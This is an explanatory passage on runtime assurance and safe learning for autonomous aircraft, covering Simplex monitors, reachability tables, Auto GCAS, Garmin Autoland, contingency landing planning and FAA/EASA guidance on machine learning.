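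Most of these guarantees assume that the environment stays the same. In GoOSE, the lower bound on a choice's safety margin can rise as data arrive but never fall, so a track that was safe in calm weather stays on the safe list in a storm. SafeOpt has the same problem with its starting choices. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the true safe region moves back and forth, and SafeOpt keeps treating its starting point as safe after the region has moved away from it.

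Their own algorithm, TVSafeOpt, assumes a limit on how fast the safety margin can change and subtracts that amount from the lower bound at every step. If the margin in the spare-thrust example can fall by 1 percentage point per hour, a track with a lower bound of 12% stays on the safe list for at most 12 hours without a new measurement. The limit plays the same role as the one in Ornik and Topcu's estimator and must also come from outside knowledge.

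Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated gas-compressor station with changing demand. Its safe set had 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and its cumulative regret was 74.9% higher. The algorithm's safety guarantee holds while the environment changes, but it is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal choice only after the changes stop. They also mention a method that other researchers tested on quadcopters, which returns to a backup policy and restarts exploration when it detects a change, but they warn that its detector may fail to respond to a change.

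The mentor method can handle changing wind if the state includes the wind, because the aircraft then asks the mentor when the wind is unfamiliar. Changes that the state leaves out are dangerous. If an aileron jams and no sensor reports it, every state still looks familiar, so the aircraft follows old advice without asking. The original theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy stay fixed. The earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues lets the risks vary over time but still assumes a fixed mentor policy. An operator could make old answers expire, but the aircraft would then have to keep asking forever. If answers expire after 1,000 trips and only the wind speed matters, it might ask a few dozen questions every 1,000 trips.

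Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion has a similar weakness. It bases the chance of return on a belief about fixed transition probabilities, so an aircraft that meets the criterion when it sets out may still be unable to return if the headwind rises. They mention a stricter version that requires return within a set number of steps. This helps because the wind has less time to change during a ten-minute return than an hour-long one, but the aircraft can't explore as far.

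If conditions change too quickly, a cautious learner may have no safe choices left. TVSafeOpt stops when its safe set becomes empty. Stopping works for an aircraft on the ground, but one in the air still needs a controller that can land it.

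## What protects the aircraft when its planner is wrong?

Runtime assurance keeps an aircraft under control when it has no choices left that are known to be safe. A monitor checks each command from the main planner and switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the aircraft enters a state it cannot recover from. The aircraft should therefore survive even if the planner keeps using a wrong model.

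In the earlier case of an outdated model, the risk on the ridge rises to 0.01 without the planner's knowledge, and the ridge is then worth only 497. Now add a monitor that recognises nine in ten would-be crashes in time, and a backup that flies the aircraft home without making the delivery. The chance of a crash falls back to 0.001 per trip, and the ridge is worth

V = 10 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 901.

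That is more than the valley's 800, so the planner's choice is right again, although its belief about the wind is still wrong. The choice is right only if the monitor catches at least 76% of would-be crashes.

### The monitor and the backup

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, engineers verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the complex controller that normally flies the aircraft. This saves a lot of work when that controller is a neural network or a large planning program.

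*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as an equation. In each control cycle, the planner proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state that this command would produce one cycle later. With C for the set of safe states, the aircraft then uses

the planner's command, if the predicted state is in C; the backup's command, otherwise.

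How the designer defines C matters a great deal. Suppose a delivery aircraft is 35 metres above the ground and sinking at 10 m/s. Each second, it falls at its current sink rate, and then its controls change that rate. The backup can reduce the rate by 5 m/s each second. The planner proposes increasing it to 15 m/s, so one second later the aircraft would be at 25 metres, sinking at 15 m/s. If C contains every state in which the aircraft hasn't hit the ground, the monitor approves the command. But the backup can't prevent a crash from that state. Even with the backup in control, the aircraft drops to 10 metres in the next second and reaches the ground in the one after.

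So C must contain only recoverable states, and from each of them the backup must lead to another state in C. If the aircraft starts in C, it stays there, because in every cycle either the planner's command leads to a state in C or the switch uses the backup's command, which does. This holds for any planner, even one that chooses its commands at random. The switch and backup also remove the trap from the planner's problem, because no command that reaches the controls can lead to a crash. All of this depends on the model behind C being right in every cycle.

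Some designs use a filter that adjusts the planner's command slightly instead of replacing it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a study of ground robots, notes that such filters have to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can cause chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth.

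### Computing the recoverable set

Reachability analysis finds the recoverable states. It starts with every state that isn't a crash and repeatedly removes those from which the aircraft could leave the remaining set within one step. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are the recoverable ones.

For the sinking aircraft, suppose that anything below 5 metres counts as a crash. The table shows the lowest acceptable height after each pass.

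| Sink rate | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 15 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m | 20 m | 30 m | 35 m |

For example, an aircraft at 30 metres and sinking at 15 m/s will be at 15 metres and sinking at 10 m/s one second later. The second pass set a minimum altitude of 20 metres for a 10 m/s sink rate, so the third pass removes the 30-metre state. A fourth pass would change nothing.

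This backup has only one manoeuvre. If a backup can choose between several, a state stays in the set as long as at least one of them keeps the aircraft inside the set for every disturbance the designer allows. The calculation is then the robust Bellman equation without rewards or discounting, with a value of 1 for surviving and 0 for crashing.

Like any worst-case plan, the result depends on the model. Suppose a downdraught can cancel the backup's correction for one second during a recovery. The lowest acceptable heights for sink rates of 5, 10 and 15 m/s then rise to 15, 30 and 50 metres. A monitor that still uses the table would let the aircraft sink at 15 m/s at a height of 35 metres. If the downdraught came, the aircraft would hit the ground in the third second. Wear can also raise the lowest acceptable height. If an old battery halves the backup's correction, the aircraft needs 57.5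 metres at 15 m/s.

A monitor that allowed for every possible downdraught would never let the aircraft descend to land, because a downdraught that could cancel the correction indefinitely would make any sinking aircraft unrecoverable.

The table needs only two variables, and the computation quickly becomes too large as their number grows. Designers therefore often use a smaller set that they can prove safe. One such set is a region of attraction, the states from which a given controller is certain to bring the aircraft back to its target. The smaller set allows less freedom, because the switch takes over in some states from which the aircraft could still have recovered later. Jäger and colleagues restore some of that freedom by preparing several backup controllers in advance, building a safe region for current conditions during operation, and switching between the backups. Their robot stayed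 safe when the experimenters injected faults and when a network trained by imitation was the main controller.

Another approach is to simulate the backup's path during operation instead of computing the set in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes this approach, in which the system can revert at any moment to the latest path it found to be safe. For the sinking aircraft, this means simulating about three seconds of recovery before each command. The simulation takes little memory and can use the latest wind measurement, but if it leaves out the downdraught, it is wrong in the same way as the table.

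### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter jets, where the fallible planner is a human pilot. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the jet's satellite position and altitude to predict its path, then compares that path with a stored terrain map. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the jet upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

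In one case Shapiro describes, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles (about 5 km) to below 4,400 feet (1,340 metres) within seconds, and his instructor's radio calls had no effect. Auto GCAS levelled the jet less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and a system that kept intervening would be useless or even dangerous. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment, which leaves little room for errors in its map or its model of the jet.

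Poor statistics nearly kept the system from entering service. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not accounted for hours flown. After correcting this, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

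Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.18%. But test pilots chose the manoeuvres, so the tests may have missed rare combinations of circumstances.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither source dates its count. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in spring 2026, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it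 to two more types of jet.

Counting saves involves judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the jet himself.

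Like the early accident data, a list of saves also lacks a denominator. It doesn't show how many equipped jets hit the ground anyway, or how often the system intervened unnecessarily. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which cause 75% of F-16 fatalities. The saves make a large benefit very plausible, but they can't establish the 98% figure.

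The F-22 applies the same idea with a simpler safe set. Its pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude before flying, whereas the F-16 and F-35 calculate a recovery height that changes with the terrain. Over varied terrain, a fixed floor is either needlessly high in some places or too low in others.

### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland has to end the flight safely, whereas Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground for a few seconds. A passenger can start Autoland with a button, or it starts automatically when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It chooses an airport, calculates a route around terrain and bad weather, contacts air traffic control and lands. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that Autoland was first certified in May 2020 and that, by October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried it.

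*PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved Autoland for another aircraft, the single-engine PC-12 PRO, in September 2026. Regulators therefore accept a machine that takes over the whole aircraft, at least in an emergency and for a narrowly defined task.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that Autoland had by then landed an aircraft in a real emergency only once. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland took over, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

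The pilots were conscious throughout. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, they had put on oxygen masks and decided to let the system finish, and the operator said they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The system nevertheless broadcast an automatic radio message that the crew was incapacitated, as the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports in *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*. The landing succeeded, although the system had wrongly inferred the crew's condition.

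One success in one emergency is consistent with a success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Trust in Autoland therefore has to come from its design, its flight tests and the certification process. The event does show that the whole sequence, from the first trigger to the stop on the runway, can work outside a test.

### Keeping a landing site within reach

Autoland looks for a landing site once an emergency has begun. Contingency planning makes sure beforehand that there will be one. The planner accepts a route only if, at every point x along it,

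min over sites i of [ time from x to site i ] ≤ flying time left − reserve.

The times have to account for the failure. Suppose a delivery aircraft's motor fails 300 metres above the ground. The aircraft glides at 20 m/s while sinking at 2 m/s, so it has 150 seconds before it reaches the ground and can cover 3 km in still air. If landing sites lie along the route at most 6 km apart, it can always reach one.

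A headwind of 10 m/s reduces the distance that it can glide forwards to 1.5 km but increases the distance backwards to 4.5 km. The two still add up to 6 km, so the same spacing works, provided the aircraft is willing to turn back. A crosswind of 10 m/s is worse. To stay on the line of the route, the aircraft has to point partly into the wind, and it covers only about 2.6 km in either direction. In the middle of each 6 km gap, there is then a stretch of about 800 metres from which it can't reach any site. (Turning also costs height, so a real planner needs closer spacing in all these cases.)

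A range check before take-off isn't enough, because rising wind can put the drone's base out of range during the flight, as in the earlier headwind example. The aircraft has to repeat the check with the wind it meets and change its route while a landing site is still in range.

Sites can become unusable too. If each site is closed 10% of the time and the aircraft has only one within reach, it will have nowhere to land in 10% of forced landings. With two sites in reach and a radio report on both, that figure falls to 1% if the sites close independently, but stays near 10% if they usually close together, as two fields under the same storm might.

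All this reduces range and makes flights longer. There may be no fields near the ridge, so an aircraft that needs one within gliding distance has to fly through the valley even on a calm day. Contingency planning is nevertheless the only protection discussed here that acts before anything has gone wrong, and it gives every backup controller a destination.

### Treating the switch as a decision problem

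Choosing when to switch is a decision under uncertainty. If the monitor waits, the aircraft may enter a state from which it cannot recover, and if it acts too early, it interrupts flights that would have ended safely. Several researchers have therefore modelled the switch as an MDP.

*Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management* (Balachandran and Atkins, 2017) describes a system for preventing loss of control, in which an aircraft leaves the range of speeds and attitudes where it responds normally, as in a stall. The system monitors the pilot or autopilot and can hand the aircraft to a controller designed to stay within that range. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP) to weigh the risk of loss of control against the risk of overriding a pilot who was coping. To solve the MDP, the designer needs probabilities for how the flight will develop with and without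 an override. These depend partly on the pilot's behaviour, which varies between people and from day to day.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a program that learned the switching rule in a simulator. A six-rotor drone had to follow a path inside a box-shaped region. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the switch worked only once per flight. The program received a reward of −1 when the drone left the region, −α when it deployed the parachute, and 0 otherwise. If the program could decide only once, it should deploy the parachute when the chance of leaving the region exceeds α, which is 10% when α = 0.1. But the program decides at every step, and waiting is often worthwhile because the next measurement may show whether the drone will stay inside the region.

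The irreversible parachute caused trouble during training, even though every simulated flight could start afresh. Q-learning has to try actions at random, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. If the program picks one of its two actions at random on just 1% of steps, it has only a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 steps without opening the parachute by accident, so its training data will include almost no completed missions. In the first experiments, the program opened the parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training it on flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute within a set distance of the boundary.

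They also restricted the program to a weighted sum of nine quantities, including the distances to the boundary, the drone's speed and the wind, because engineers can check a weighted sum far more easily than a neural network. In simulated flights with random wind, the learned rule consistently did better than the distance rule on the trade-off between staying inside the region and avoiding unnecessary deployments. The distance rule was a weak baseline, though, because it reacts the same way whether the drone is flying towards the boundary or along it. A rule based on stopping distance would have been a harder test.

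This approach still depends on both assumptions. The winds in training and testing followed the same distribution, chosen so that an unprotected drone left the region on about a quarter of its flights. If real winds are stronger, the learned rule may wait too long to deploy the parachute. The program also learned the consequences of leaving the region by leaving it repeatedly, which is possible only with resets. In addition, the simulated parachute affected only vertical motion. A real drone descending under a parachute at 5 m/s from a height of 100 metres could drift 200 metres in a 10 m/s wind, and so leave the region even after a correct deployment.

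However, the assumptions now cover a much smaller problem. Lazarus and colleagues argue that predicting whether an aircraft will be safe for the next few seconds is far easier than navigating it to its destination. As with ACAS X, the short horizon limits how much model errors can build up. A designer can also pair the learned rule with a verified one, so that the learned rule may switch earlier than the verified rule would, but never later.

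### False alarms and shared faults

A monitor can be worth having even if it raises many false alarms, the usual complaint about monitors. With the ridge risk at its original 0.001, a monitor that catches 90% of would-be crashes raises the ridge's value from 909 to about 989. If the monitor also aborts some safe trips, which then earn nothing, by this measure it is still worth having until it aborts about 8% of them.

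The effect of false alarms on people may be more serious. If the monitor aborts only 1% of safe trips, it produces about 11 false alarms for every real one, because real danger is rare. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the monitor or switch it off, just as many pilots don't follow collision-avoidance advisories. This risk is a good reason for the developers of Auto GCAS to put non-interference ahead of preventing collisions. With a backup like the parachute, a false alarm also ends the mission and may damage the aircraft.

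Reducing false alarms usually means switching later, which leaves a smaller safety margin. Adjusting the threshold only trades false alarms for late switches, whereas a more accurate model or a better sensor can reduce both.

A shared fault is harder to deal with because it can disable both the planner and its protection. Suppose the ridge risk is 0.01, but half the dangerous situations come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses. If the monitor misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, it prevents only 45% of crashes. The ridge is then worth about 641, well below the valley.

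Taiwan's air force may have had a case of this kind. One of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, before the fleet had received Auto GCAS, and many people asked whether the system would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against assuming that it would have. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed. The air force later said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). In May, investigators were still decoding the flight recorder and the cause was unknown.

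The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, power and computer. This adds weight, which matters on a small drone, and the monitor and planner always still share some sources of error. Auto GCAS, for example, needs satellite positions and a terrain map, and a planner that navigates with the same map will share its errors. Separate sensors can also fail for the same reason, as the airspeed tubes did in the Air France accident, leaving the crew with the same unreliable readings as the autopilot.

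### Making the assumptions nearly true

The other main protection is to restrict where and when the aircraft flies. An operational domain lists the weather, airspace, traffic and equipment conditions in which a system may work. Inside a well-chosen domain, the model is close to stationary because the operator has excluded most of what changes.

In the earlier example with one windy trip in ten, the operator could keep the planner that ignores wind but forbid ridge flights when it is windy. This would raise the value of the operation from 840 to 899, as much as switching to a planner that uses wind readings. The rule requires a wind reading before each trip but no retraining.

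The limit has to allow for change during the flight. If the aircraft can handle 12 m/s over the ridge, and the wind can rise by 4 m/s before it lands, the operator should stop departures at 8 m/s. A monitor must check during the flight that the aircraft is still inside its domain, and the aircraft needs a plan for when it is not, such as diverting to the nearest landing site.

Freezing the model before service makes approval much simpler, because the aircraft flies the same software that engineers tested. A frozen program can still estimate the wind, update the probability of each weather regime and recalculate its route, as long as the rules for doing so stay fixed. If a network adapts by using its recent history, engineers would have to test it on long sequences of changing conditions as well as on single situations.

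A frozen model goes out of date, so the operator also needs a schedule for retraining it. In the earlier example of slow wear, where the valley became the better route after about 150 trips, a review every 100 trips would come in time, but a yearly review of an aircraft that flies daily would come too late. Each new version needs its own tests, because retraining can make a planner worse in conditions it used to handle well.

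### What the FAA and EASA ask for

Both agencies apply existing safety rules to new software. Under their guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. To demonstrate this from flight hours alone, an operator would need roughly 3 billion hours without such a failure.

Runtime assurance divides the safety burden between the planner and its monitor and backup. If the planner leads the aircraft into danger once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup may fail in at most one in a million of those dangers to keep the combined rate to one failure in a billion hours. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate that low. Even the 1,670 successful recoveries by Auto GCAS support an upper limit of only about one failure in 550. Most of the evidence must therefore come from analysing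 the design, which is much easier for a fixed manoeuvre than for a learned planner. The industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use runtime assurance to bound a complex function.

EASA has published the more detailed guidance on machine learning. *EASA Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under this guidance, the applicant should define the operational domain, show that the training data cover it, and monitor whether the system stays inside that domain. The guidance assumes that training ends before approval and excludes systems that keep learning in service. EASA's first formal regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, followed in November 2025 and also concentrates on assistance and teamwork.

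The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy, not a set of requirements. It treats safety assurance for "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, as a different problem from assurance for "learning" systems, which continue to change. It proposes moving in steps, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience.

None of these documents describes an established way for a manufacturer to get approval for an aircraft that rewrites its own planner in flight. For now, the agencies aim to keep the software unchanged and the conditions close to those in which engineers tested it. This rules out most of the in-flight learning methods, but not the estimators and replanning methods that follow fixed rules. The caution seems justified because a system that can change itself could invalidate its test results within a single flight.

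### Narrow domains and changes inside them

A domain can become so narrow that the aircraft is often grounded. Suppose the operator sets six conditions, for wind, visibility, icing, traffic, radio coverage and temperature, and each holds 90% of the time. If they are independent, all six hold only 53% of the time. A delivery service that can't fly almost half the time may not survive, and its operator will want to widen the limits before much evidence supports doing so.

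Operators can widen a domain step by step, as safe exploration does when it approaches the ridge. For example, they might raise the wind limit by 1 m/s after enough flights at the old limit with a good safety margin. This works for conditions with a measurable margin, but less well for traffic, where a few new aircraft of an unfamiliar type can matter more than a small rise in the total number.

Conditions inside the domain can change in ways that its definition doesn't cover, and the monitor that checks the domain would not detect those changes. A wind farm at the end of the ridge could increase turbulence while the wind speed at the weather mast stays within limits. A rival's new route planner could change the flow of traffic without changing its density.

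Runtime assurance can help reveal such changes, because the aircraft usually survives when the monitor intervenes. The crash detector described earlier took about 500 flights and five crashes to register that the ridge risk had risen from 0.001 to 0.01. If a monitor prevents 90% of would-be crashes and the operator counts these along with actual crashes, detection still takes about 500 flights, but the operator loses an average of 0.5 aircraft instead of five. A single aircraft could then collect all the evidence, with a 59% chance of surviving five such events.

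False alarms weaken this evidence. If the monitor intervenes on 1% of safe flights, an intervention is only about 1.8 times as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one, and the detector needs roughly 2,000 flights to tell the two apart. Engineers can avoid most of that delay by examining the flight data after each intervention and counting only the interventions that responded to real danger.
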